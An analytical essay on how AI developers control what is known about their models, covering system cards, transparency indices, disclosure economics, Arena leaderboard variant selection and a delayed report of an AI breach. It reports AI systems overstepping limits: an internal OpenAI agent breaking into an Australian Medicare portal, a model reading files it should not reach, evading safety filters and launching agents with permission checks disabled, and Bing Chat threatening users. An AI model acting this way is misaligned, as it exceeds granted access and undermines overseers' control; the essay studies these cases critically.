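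For AISI, the gatekeeper view seems to me the better account of who gets access, although a foreign institute needs permission from the developer as well as from Washington. For the US government itself, I think the other view is closer to the truth. Washington can apply enormous pressure, but nothing on the public record shows it obtaining a particular log or test result that a developer wanted to withhold.

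A developer's refusal to submit a model would be the clearest reason to change that assessment. If a major developer declined to submit a covered model and released it without consequences, the framework would be as voluntary as the White House says. If the government instead responded with an export order or a cancelled contract, the developer's permission would look like a formality. No such refusal has become public, which is compatible with both views, since a company that always agrees might be eager or afraid.

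Transluce has promised to report what it asked OpenAI for and what OpenAI declined to provide. If the US centre published the same for its evaluations, outsiders could see whether its testers regularly got records that developers had at first refused. They could also look for findings that a developer had missed or left out of its own account, which, if frequent, would show that the government does more than read what it is given.

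Mythos 5.1 could provide evidence about what has kept Britain's AISI from getting access. If the US government has really dropped its objection, AISI needs only Anthropic's permission. If AISI then gets the model promptly, the US government was probably the only obstacle, but if Anthropic still withholds it, the decision was at least partly the company's own.

British officials who wanted to know what Mythos 5.1 could do had to rely on Anthropic's description or on whatever the US government chose to share. If they accepted Anthropic's description for lack of anything better, the company's informational authority with the British government would have grown because of a restriction that the US government had reportedly requested. Control over access can make a government more dependent on a developer's word even when someone else exercises that control.

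## System cards as the public record

British officials who wanted to know about Mythos 5.1 could at least read Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which came out on 1 September and runs to more than 200 pages. It covers both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter safeguards in Fable and looser ones in Mythos. Premise 3 is that a developer chooses which of its own findings to publish, and when. Developers make many of these choices in their system cards.

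### From smile detectors to Claude

System cards grew out of a much smaller idea. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that anyone releasing a machine-learning model should attach a record of one or two pages. The record would cover what the model was for, what data its makers had used, and how well it worked for different groups of people. One of the paper's examples was a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs, with error rates broken down by age and gender.

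An outsider with enough photographs could check the model card for a smile detector, which does only one thing. A large language model has thousands of uses, and its safety depends partly on the filters and monitoring around it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a "system card" that covered some of these safeguards as well as the model.

Developers never settled on a common format for system cards. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) compared documents from five leading developers and found that Meta emphasised the environmental footprint of Llama 4, while OpenAI gave most space to safety tests of GPT-5. They also read 100 model cards on Hugging Face and counted 947 different section names, 97 of which were used for information about how to use a model.

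### The card for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is dated 22 September, the day the company released the model. It begins with tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for catastrophic risks. The tests cover chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and the risk that the model acts against its makers' wishes. Anthropic then reports on the model's hacking skills, its responses to harmful requests and its behaviour as an agent.

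Readers can check some of these claims themselves, and an outside evaluator looked into one of them. The rest depend on Anthropic's word.

| Claim about Opus 5.5 | Who else can check it | Limits of the check |
|---|---|---|
| It is better than Opus 5 at coding and long professional tasks | Any customer | Results vary with the task, tools and settings |
| It rarely refuses harmless requests | Any customer | Customers may try different requests from Anthropic's |
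| Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, a way round the safeguards | Any customer could find one | No customer can show that none exists |
| Outside testing of its AI research abilities agreed with Anthropic's conclusion | METR | Ten business days, and no check against Anthropic's threshold |
| It can't do what is needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons | Only people with special access | Safeguards block the relevant questions |
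| Internal measures don't show that AI has doubled the pace of development for a sustained period | Only people with Anthropic's records | The records are private |
| A version with reduced safety training is slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 at running a covert influence campaign | Only people with that version | Anthropic doesn't sell it |

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It has CB-2 capabilities if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

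The first verdict is an admission against Anthropic's interest, because the company then applies safeguards that hinder some legitimate biologists. The second is a reassurance, which Anthropic reached largely by comparing Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across these tests, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The reassurance therefore depends heavily on the verdict about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said it held "with some uncertainty".

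For that earlier verdict, Anthropic used two automated tests aimed at CB-2. One involved modelling and designing RNA sequences, and the other predicting which altered versions of a virus's protein shell could still package genetic material. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that the newest automated CB-2 test its authors knew of dated from May 2026. It urges Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, expand human-run evaluations and carry out independent risk assessments.

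The safeguards on Opus 5.5 prevent customers from settling the question themselves. Biologists can use Mythos 5.1 with looser safeguards, but only if Anthropic has vetted them.

### Has AI doubled the pace?

METR (2026), an outside organization, checked the claim about AI research before release. It had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 and tested the model on five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

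METR also said that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic wrote in the card's executive summary that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". This is true, but a hurried reader could easily think METR had confirmed the determination.

Anthropic's main claim here was that its internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". Six weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a much deeper study, allowed a rough test of this claim. METR spent 11 weeks on it and had access to staff interviews and to data about how Anthropic trains its models, how much compute it uses and how its unreleased models perform. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark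 scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI but warned that this share was very uncertain. A speed of 1.9 times the old pace is an increase of 0.9, and 80 per cent of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Anthropic's sentence is consistent with that estimate. At the top of the interval, the same calculation gives about 2.4, and the sentence would look wrong.

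Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". thezvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and writes that METR's findings surprised many people, including METR's own team, but not him. Outsiders can't easily judge whether Cotra is right, because METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this study, a broader right than it had under its October arrangement with METR.

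I think the card's sentence was defensible when Anthropic published it, though it could have reassured readers too much. A developer that has not doubled its pace may still have increased it by half or more. thezvi reports that the same card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, so a careful reader could have learned this in September.

### How true statements can shape the debate

Even if every sentence in the system card for Mythos 5.1 is true, Anthropic still decided which risks to discuss and at what length. It spent 27 pages on the model's own welfare and about 16 on chemical and biological tests. The contents list has no section on employment or energy use. It is worth asking whether a model can suffer, but a labour ministry would find little in the card to help it plan.

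Anthropic also runs most of the tests itself and decides what the results mean. In one test, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards planned and ran simulated covert influence campaigns. The model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and seemed too easy to show differences between strong models.

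This reasoning is reasonable, since a high score on an easy test proves little. But Anthropic designed the test, chose the range and then decided that reaching it wasn't enough. A cautious regulator might have treated the model as over the threshold until a better test showed otherwise. Both responses are consistent with the score, and the card reports the company's response and its reasons.

Developers can also change the thresholds themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel chemical and biological weapons, the subjects of the two verdicts examined above. A revision may make a threshold clearer or stricter, but Anthropic was revising the standard by which it would judge its own next model.

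Critics often accept Anthropic's questions while disputing its answers. The LessWrong critique is about whether Anthropic had good grounds for its verdict on CB-2, and Cotra asks whether the company has reached dramatic acceleration as its policy defines it. A government might care more about whether its own regulators could keep up with a developer moving 1.5 times as fast as before, and a factor of two has no special importance for that question. So Anthropic can influence what people argue about even when they don't defer to it on the facts.

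The publication date also matters because reporters want to write about a model on the day it comes out, and Anthropic released the card and the model together. On its launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic emphasised that the model had the best scores so far on the company's automated audit of behaviour. In the card, it also disclosed that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards used in Anthropic's products.

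Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) appeared the next day. It reported that the model tried to get round its assigned limits about 85 per cent less often than Opus 5, and quoted two enthusiastic customers. It included Anthropic's warning that current evaluations can't identify every failure before release, but didn't mention the low refusal rate, even though that result was public.

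### Scoring disclosure

Two projects have tried to measure how much developers disclose. One, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores companies out of 100 on what they reveal about how they build their models, what those models can do and how people use them. The December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, gave 13 companies a mean score of 41, down 17 points in a year. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney to 95 for IBM.

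The fall in the mean is hard to interpret. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes it to the choices of individual companies, but also explains that the team had updated its criteria for the first time. Some of the new ones were more demanding, so a company could have disclosed as much as the year before and still lost points. The index also covered four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney.

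Seven of the companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers prepared the other six, including Anthropic's, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). A low score may therefore partly reflect a company's unwillingness to take part.

The AI Transparency Atlas scores models on documentation found online, without requesting information from developers. Mamirov and colleagues built a program that searches the web for documents about a model and gives them to three language models. Each of the three classifies every item on a list as covered in detail, only mentioned or omitted, and the majority classification determines the score. Safety evaluations account for 25 per cent of the total and critical risks, such as weapons and hacking, for 20 per cent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

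The 50 models lost the most points for missing information about deception, 148 out of a possible 200 (four per model). They also lost 124 out of 200 on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 out of 200 on child safety. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic did best, with about 80 per cent overall.

xAI is therefore among the least transparent companies in one measurement and among the most transparent in the other. The projects looked at different models, which may account for part of the gap. They also valued different things. The Atlas gives most weight to safety documents of the kind that leading developers now publish, while the Stanford index also gives credit for facts about training and the effects of a model on society, which they mostly keep to themselves. A minister who heard only that xAI had scored 80 per cent, or only that it had scored 14, would get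 a very misleading impression of what the company discloses.

The Atlas describes a framework with 23 subsections, but its table lists 36. It gives the same score, one point, for publishing the results of red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, as for naming the organisation that made the model.

A more basic problem is that neither project can tell whether a disclosure is true. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the only puzzles the company had trained the model on from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, were the public training puzzles, when it had also trained on the public test puzzles. The published scores came from a separate set that the model had not trained on, so the mistake probably did little harm, and Anthropic corrected it in a changelog. But only the company could have known that the original statement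 was false, and a program that looks for specific and detailed statements would have rated it as highly as the corrected one.

### Late and missing cards

Many developers promise to publish safety information about important models, and some laws now require it. But in 2025, several of the largest developers released models before publishing a model card or system card, or without publishing one. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a model card about three weeks later, after telling TechCrunch that the launch was experimental. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, but its model card is dated 20 August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card and told TechCrunch that it didn't plan to write one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

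In each case people could already use the model, so outsiders could test what it did, but they couldn't see how the developer had tested it or why it had considered the model safe enough to release. Google's and OpenAI's explanations also relied on labels. If a developer can call a launch "experimental" or a model "not frontier", it can decide for itself when the duty to publish begins.

Part of a model's documentation can also be delayed. Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and on 10 February it published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users or makers. The first changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is dated 6 February, so the card came out at least four days before the sabotage report. The changelog also records a correction to the card's description of an earlier promise. The card first described the promise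 as applying to "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic changed this to "all future frontier models", explaining that the new wording matched the original promise. A reader who relied on the first version would have expected more than the company had committed to.

A more important gap in 2026 concerned internal models. Anthropic publishes a card each time it releases a model, so internal models don't usually get one. The Indian Express reports that METR's November study covered three recent internal models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which had finished training between July and October.

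Unreleased models raised the estimate of how quickly Anthropic was improving. The system card for its smaller Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher, at 1.9, because it included results from models the company hadn't launched, Infobae reports. The card's figure was accurate for the models it covered, but it didn't include the most recent evidence.

Anthropic partly fills this gap with its risk reports, which it expects to publish every three to six months. Anthropic says these reports go beyond the analysis in its system cards, and the August 2026 report covers Model 2 by name. The reports give governments some information about internal models before release, but on the company's timetable.

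### What the cards give critics

Despite these faults, the public would know much less without the cards. People know about Opus 5.5's low refusal rate, Mythos 5.1's high manipulation score and the error about training data because Anthropic disclosed them. Anthropic also disclosed that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach.

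Cards also let readers see when a company changes its mind, and why. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, cited the company's assessment that Fable 5 posed "very low" alignment risk, meaning the risk of catastrophic harm from a model pursuing aims its makers didn't intend. By September the company rated that risk as "low rather than very low" for Mythos 5.1, and explained that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

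Outsiders use what system cards disclose. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi worked through the July card section by section and complained that Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so the company was "going on vibes". He could make that criticism only because Anthropic had described the tests and its reasoning. In *GPT 5.5*, he called OpenAI's card "stingy" beside the "giant doorstops" that Anthropic produces. A shorter card gives critics less to object to, which discourages companies from writing longer ones.

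The length of a system card is also a drawback, because few officials can read 200 pages in the week a model comes out. Most will rely on the executive summary, which gives the developer's interpretation. But specialists do read the whole card, and officials can read their analyses, which wouldn't be possible if the developer hadn't published a card.

### Does admitting faults cost a developer authority?

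A system card that reports a model's failures can damage the model's reputation while improving the developer's. An official who learns that Opus 5.5 was worse than its predecessors at refusing malicious requests has a reason to trust the model less, but she may trust Anthropic more because the company told her. This matters because a developer's informational authority depends on people trusting its account.

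An admission should improve that reputation more when the company gave up more by making it. Customers would probably have noticed within weeks if Opus 5.5 was too willing to help with malicious coding, so Anthropic lost little by saying so first. The same is true of most faults that show up in ordinary use, so a company could disclose many of them just to seem candid.

Admissions are better evidence of a developer's honesty when nobody outside could have discovered what they disclose. Anthropic disclosed that its internal monitoring had caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working round safety filters, and very rare cases of it launching other agents with permission checks switched off. These happened in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the internal responses it monitored. Anthropic could have kept quiet about them with very little risk of exposure.

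Even then, an official shouldn't take the disclosure as support for everything else in the card. A developer usually publishes a card after it has decided to release the model, so the card describes faults that the developer was willing to accept. Disclosing those faults doesn't show that the developer would have been equally frank about one that threatened the release. Anthropic could also sincerely believe that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2 and be wrong, because the tests were too weak to show what the model could do.

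Still, this is one way control over a model can produce authority that equally able outsiders can't match. An admission is impressive only if the person making it could have stayed silent. METR can earn trust by being open about the weaknesses of its own methods, but it sacrifices nothing when it reports a fault in Claude. Anthropic does sacrifice something when it reports one, and it can do so only because it has private knowledge of the model to disclose. If readers later found out that Anthropic had confessed to the minor faults and withheld a serious one, they would have good reason to reconsider the trust those confessions had earned.

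## Selective disclosure

Selective disclosure means publishing some true findings while withholding or delaying others, so that the published part misleads people about the whole. Developers can do this because they choose what goes into their system cards. But an audience that knows about the selection may not be misled. An official who suspects that a card leaves out a serious fault, for example, can draw conclusions from the omission. Economists have studied this problem since about 1980, mostly with sellers and buyers in mind, and they first concluded that selection shouldn't work at all.

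### Silence as bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100 each. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and may give the exact number, be vague or say nothing. He can't lie, because buyers can count the apples later. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a seller who says nothing must have an empty box. He therefore does best by stating the true number, however low it is.

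The same thing should happen with safety tests. Suppose many developers have each run a test scored from 0 to 100, where higher is safer and every score is equally likely. If they all stay silent, outsiders will assume that each scored about 50, so developers above 50 gain by publishing. Once those developers have published, the average among the silent ones is 25, so those above 25 gain by publishing too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until everyone with a score above zero has published.

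Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for what he called a persuasion game, in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, reports to a buyer or a regulator and can conceal data but can't misreport them. In equilibrium the regulator assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the firm's best response is to disclose everything. If developers and ministries were playing this game, premise 3 would be true but harmless, because a developer free to choose what to publish would publish everything.

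Real sellers often stay silent, and Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, treat the reason as one of the main theoretical questions in the field. Unravelling depends on several assumptions, which for an AI developer would be these:

- Outsiders can verify what the developer publishes, so it can't get away with lying.
- Publishing costs the developer nothing, including in lost secrets.
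- Outsiders know that the developer has the result.
- They agree about which results are better.
- They can take in everything the developer publishes.
- They draw the sceptical conclusion when it says nothing.

Even for ordinary products, it is a strong assumption that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that when a product has several attributes and customers value them differently, a firm may keep its quality secret even if disclosure is free. People disagree even more about AI models. A high score on a hacking test may please investors and alarm a ministry that worries about power grids. If the developer doesn't publish the score, the ministry can't tell whether it was low enough to disappoint investors or high enough to alarm officials.

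Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only a few pieces of data. He found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a developer runs 20 unrelated tests, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and has room for five in its executive summary. On average, the best five scores have a mean of about 86, and the lowest of them is about 76. A minister who assumes that these five are typical will think the model averages about 86. A more sceptical minister will assume that the other 15 scores lie between 0 and 76, which puts their average at about 38 and correctly puts the average of all 20 at about 50. She can work this out only because she knows that there were 20 tests.

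### Tests that may not exist

Milgrom acknowledged that his main model assumes buyers can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested modeling concealment by letting the amount of data vary in a way that buyers can't check. Dye (1985) similarly explained, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, why managers might keep quiet about what they know. If some managers have nothing to report, those with bad news can hide among them.

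Dye's idea applies to a safety test with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Suppose the developer has run the test with probability p, and outsiders can't tell whether it has. The developer can prove its score by publishing it, but it can't prove that it never ran the test. It will publish any score above some cutoff, t, and otherwise say nothing.

Outsiders who hear nothing have to consider two possibilities. With probability 1 − p, the developer never ran the test, and the best guess for its score is 50. With probability p × t/100, it ran the test and scored below t, and the best guess is t/2. Weighting the two guesses by their probabilities gives:

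estimate after silence = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (t/100) × (t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × (t/100)]

A developer that scored exactly t will get credit for t if it publishes and for this estimate if it doesn't. At the cutoff it must be indifferent, so the two are equal. If x stands for t/100, the equation simplifies to px² + 2(1 − p)x − (1 − p) = 0, and its positive solution is:

t/100 = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

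| Chance that the developer ran the test | Cutoff for publishing | Chance of silence | Share of silences that hide a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.4 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 33.3 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 24.0 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 9.1 | 10% | 90% |

When the chance of a test is 75 per cent, half of the developers that stay silent are hiding a bad result. A developer that scored 10 can say nothing and be rated at 33.3. A developer that never ran the test is also rated at 33.3, although its model would be expected to score 50. Untested developers are therefore rated too low because others hide bad results, and they can't easily correct this because it is hard to prove that a test never took place.

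As outsiders become surer that the developer ran the test, the cutoff falls towards zero and unravelling returns. A developer can therefore hide a bad result by keeping secret which tests it ran. If it had to publish a list of its tests, even without scores, outsiders would take any missing score as a sign of a bad result. So a developer may resist publishing the list even if the list itself contains nothing embarrassing.

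Developers sometimes commit to certain tests in advance, which makes it harder to leave out the results unnoticed. Anthropic's policy calls for tests on biological weapons and the automation of AI research, so a system card that skipped them would look suspicious. The company has made no comparable commitment to study each model's effects on employment. When a card has no section on employment, a labour ministry can't tell whether Anthropic disliked what it found or never studied the subject.

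All of this assumes that outsiders consider results the developer may have withheld. If they instead assume that a model with no published score was never tested, and still expect it to score 50, the developer will hide every score below 50. If the chance of a test is 75 per cent, models with no published score will average 35, and outsiders will overrate them by 15 points. Sceptical outsiders will often be wrong about a particular model but right on average. A developer's control over its findings therefore raises its standing most among people who don't consider what it left out, and may lower its standing among people who do.

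### Claims that nobody can check

Grossman, Milgrom and Dye all assume that whatever a seller discloses is true. But before release, outsiders can't check most of what a developer says about how often its model fails or what it can't do. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for statements like these, which the speaker can make at no expense and the listener can't verify. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed them in 1982.

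Suppose a developer knows its model's true safety score, and officials will regulate the model according to their best estimate of that score. The developer wants them to overestimate the score by 10 points but not by much more, perhaps because an accident would ruin the company. If officials believed exact figures, a developer with a score of 60 would report 70. Officials would learn to subtract 10, and the developer would then report 80, so no exact figure could stay credible.

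A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose the developer says only "low" for scores below 30 and "high" for scores above 30. Officials will estimate 15 when they hear "low" and 65 when they hear "high". A developer whose score is exactly 30 would like them to believe 40, which is midway between those estimates, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Developers with lower scores would rather say "low" and those with higher scores would rather say "high", so both messages are honest. With a bias of 10 points, the developer can't credibly use more than two messages, and once the bias reaches 25 points, officials should ignore everything it says.

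This fits the invented case in which officials dismissed a developer's warning because they thought the developer was so eager to look powerful that its words meant nothing. It also suggests that a developer's rough verdict, such as calling a risk "low rather than very low", may be more credible than an unverifiable percentage.

The theoretical model leaves out reputation. A developer that expects to make many more claims, some of which outsiders will eventually check, has more reason to be honest now. If a ministry accepts an exact figure that it can't verify, it is presumably relying on the developer's record or being credulous. The developer's control over the AI model doesn't make the figure more credible in either case.

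### The best of many runs

A developer can also mislead people by selecting among repeated runs of one test. Suppose it has ten equally good variants of a model, and each variant's score includes normally distributed random error. The best of the ten scores will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of the error's typical size) above the variants' true level. The gap grows to about 2 standard deviations with 27 variants and 2.25 with 50. The developer can publish the best score, truthfully describe how it got that score, and still make the model look better than it is.

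A developer would want the lowest score on a test of dangerous abilities. If a model's true score is 50 and the error has a standard deviation of 5, the lowest of ten runs will be about 42. Readers can correct for this selection only if they know there were ten runs. OpenAI therefore helped readers by saying roughly how many mathematical problems it had given its model.

The best-documented example of this kind of selection concerns Arena, a leaderboard based on people's choices between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It also used about 5,800 random comparisons, collected from the site in the first three months of 2025, to find out which companies were testing unreleased models there.

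"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in the lead-up to the release of Llama 4. Google tested 10, and academic laboratories tested none. Meta's total was 43 when counting Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Companies could see how each variant scored, release the one they liked and leave the other scores unpublished.

Singh and colleagues then tried this themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a small model without telling Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. Those scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models in between.

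Their simulations are less convincing, because they give two incompatible figures for how much private testing raises the best score: about 100 points with ten variants in one passage, and about 50 points with 20 variants in another. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they started asking questions after Arena seemed to be showing one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals. Cohere had something to gain from changes to the rules, though that doesn't make the researchers wrong.

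LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. It also disputed the size of the effect, estimating that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in. It noted that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error.

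The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, usefully distinguishes real differences between variants from luck in their scores. Choosing a variant that is really better isn't cheating, and helping companies do so is part of a benchmark's job. Only the part of the score that comes from luck is misleading, and Singh and colleagues' simulation combined it with the part that comes from real differences.

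The published margins of error, about 21 points either way for the two identical copies, help to show how much luck matters. If these are the usual 95 per cent intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points, so the best of ten equally good variants would gain about 16 points by luck and the best of 27 about 21. Arena's estimate of 11 points for 50 variants implies a standard deviation of about 5, which is plausible for a model with more votes. A company would need a standard deviation of about 65 to gain 100 points from ten variants by luck alone.

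The operators therefore seem right that 100 points greatly overstates the effect of luck. But the overlapping margins don't resolve the complaint about the identical copies, which got different scores by chance. A company allowed to pick the higher score can benefit from that luck. Even a gain of 10 or 20 points matters, because the best closed model led the best open-weight one by perhaps 48 points in March 2026.

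Choosing a variant that really does better on Arena can also mislead people who take the score as a measure of general quality. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on data that was 70 per cent from Arena raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. Companies that test more variants also collect more Arena data. Arena's operators replied that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how people would vote. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but a company can still raise a model's score without improving it much on other tasks.

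Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply avoided what he thought was the most interesting point. Arena's operators had stressed that they published only the score of the model a company released. Willison objected that if companies can test dozens of models and leave the other scores unpublished, the public loses a good indication of how well those companies build useful models.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently and limit each provider to perhaps three private variants at a time. Arena later changed its rules, but not in the way they most wanted. Under the policy LMArena (2025) published that September, companies may still test several variants and receive the results privately. When a company releases a variant it has tested, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This should remove most of the luck from the final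 score, but readers still won't know how many variants the company tried or how badly the others did.

Developers can't order Arena, a third party, to change a vote. But Arena let them decide which model to release, and so which score the public saw. The same problem arises with an outside evaluator whose reports need a developer's approval.

### The Medicare breach

A developer that eventually publishes all its findings can still mislead people in the meantime by delaying the unfavourable ones. Suppose it makes one favourable and one unfavourable finding every week, and publishes the favourable ones at once and the unfavourable ones 12 weeks late. For the first 12 weeks, the public sees only favourable findings. After a year, it has seen all 52 favourable findings but only the 40 oldest unfavourable ones. A government that has to decide this month about a model launched last month gets little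 help from findings published months later.

OpenAI took about 12 weeks to tell Australia that one of its agents had broken into a government portal for statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages presented to the Australian parliament in November, which show what happened during those weeks.

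| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
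| 6 October | OpenAI tells a parliamentary inquiry that its response was "not good enough" | 109 |

The agent had been researching medical spending and lacked the safeguards of a public model. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and Australian officials rated the impact as low.

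OpenAI seems not to have known about the breach for most of those 83 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of it in August while reviewing training incidents after the attack on Hugging Face. Its silence for the first seven or so weeks was therefore a failure of monitoring. Only its silence over the following month, between its own record and its email, could have been selective disclosure.

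During that month, on 3 September, OpenAI began offering Astra to selected customers. Nothing on the public record shows that it delayed the email because of the launch. But whether or not the delay was deliberate, people assessing the launch didn't know about the breach.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave the inquiry a different reason. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it was better to give people partial information. He also said staff had thought of the breach as a "technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

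Both explanations are plausible, but neither is a strong reason to wait a month. Services Australia had the portal's logs and its own security team, so it could have helped establish the facts. It confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline in only five days, even though nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. After another incident around the end of September, OpenAI warned the state government of New South Wales within 48 hours.

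A sceptical official could not have learned about the breach from OpenAI's silence. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. In terms of Dye's model, Services Australia had no particular reason in August to think that OpenAI had found anything about its portal, so it could infer nothing from OpenAI's silence. The Hugging Face attack had already given governments a reason to ask OpenAI what else its agents had done, but each agency could still assume that the answer did not involve its own systems.

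The Australian government delayed some of the news too. Services Australia briefed advisers to the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, on 17 September, two days after confirming the flaw. Her team told the prime minister's office on 19 September, and Anthony Albanese told the public later that month. On 18 September, three days after the portal went offline, Services Australia's chief information security officer said he would ask OpenAI to promise not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. Officials had some reason for caution because they were still fixing the code and checking the logs, but they were also worried about how the announcement would look.

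### Reasons to withhold

Some findings should stay private, at least for a while, because they would help attackers or let rivals copy an expensive training method. Either reason might lead a developer with excellent results to stay silent, so it is wrong to assume that publishing has no downside.

Self-serving secrecy can look the same from outside as secrecy with a good reason. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) describe how Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant sometimes became aggressive and threatened users after its launch in February 2023. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on the incident. Casper and colleagues think a report would have helped researchers but not the company's public relations. They are probably right that Microsoft had an incentive to stay quiet, but that doesn't prove this was its motive. Microsoft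 might also have worried about revealing how the system worked.

Dye's distinction between proprietary and nonproprietary information suggests a way to judge these cases. He called information nonproprietary if releasing it would change a firm's share price but not its future earnings, as with a manager's forecast of annual profits. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) uses the distinction to explain why managers who could prove what they know might still disclose only some of it. For an unreleased model, the corresponding question is whether publishing a finding would do harm even if nobody's opinion of the developer changed.

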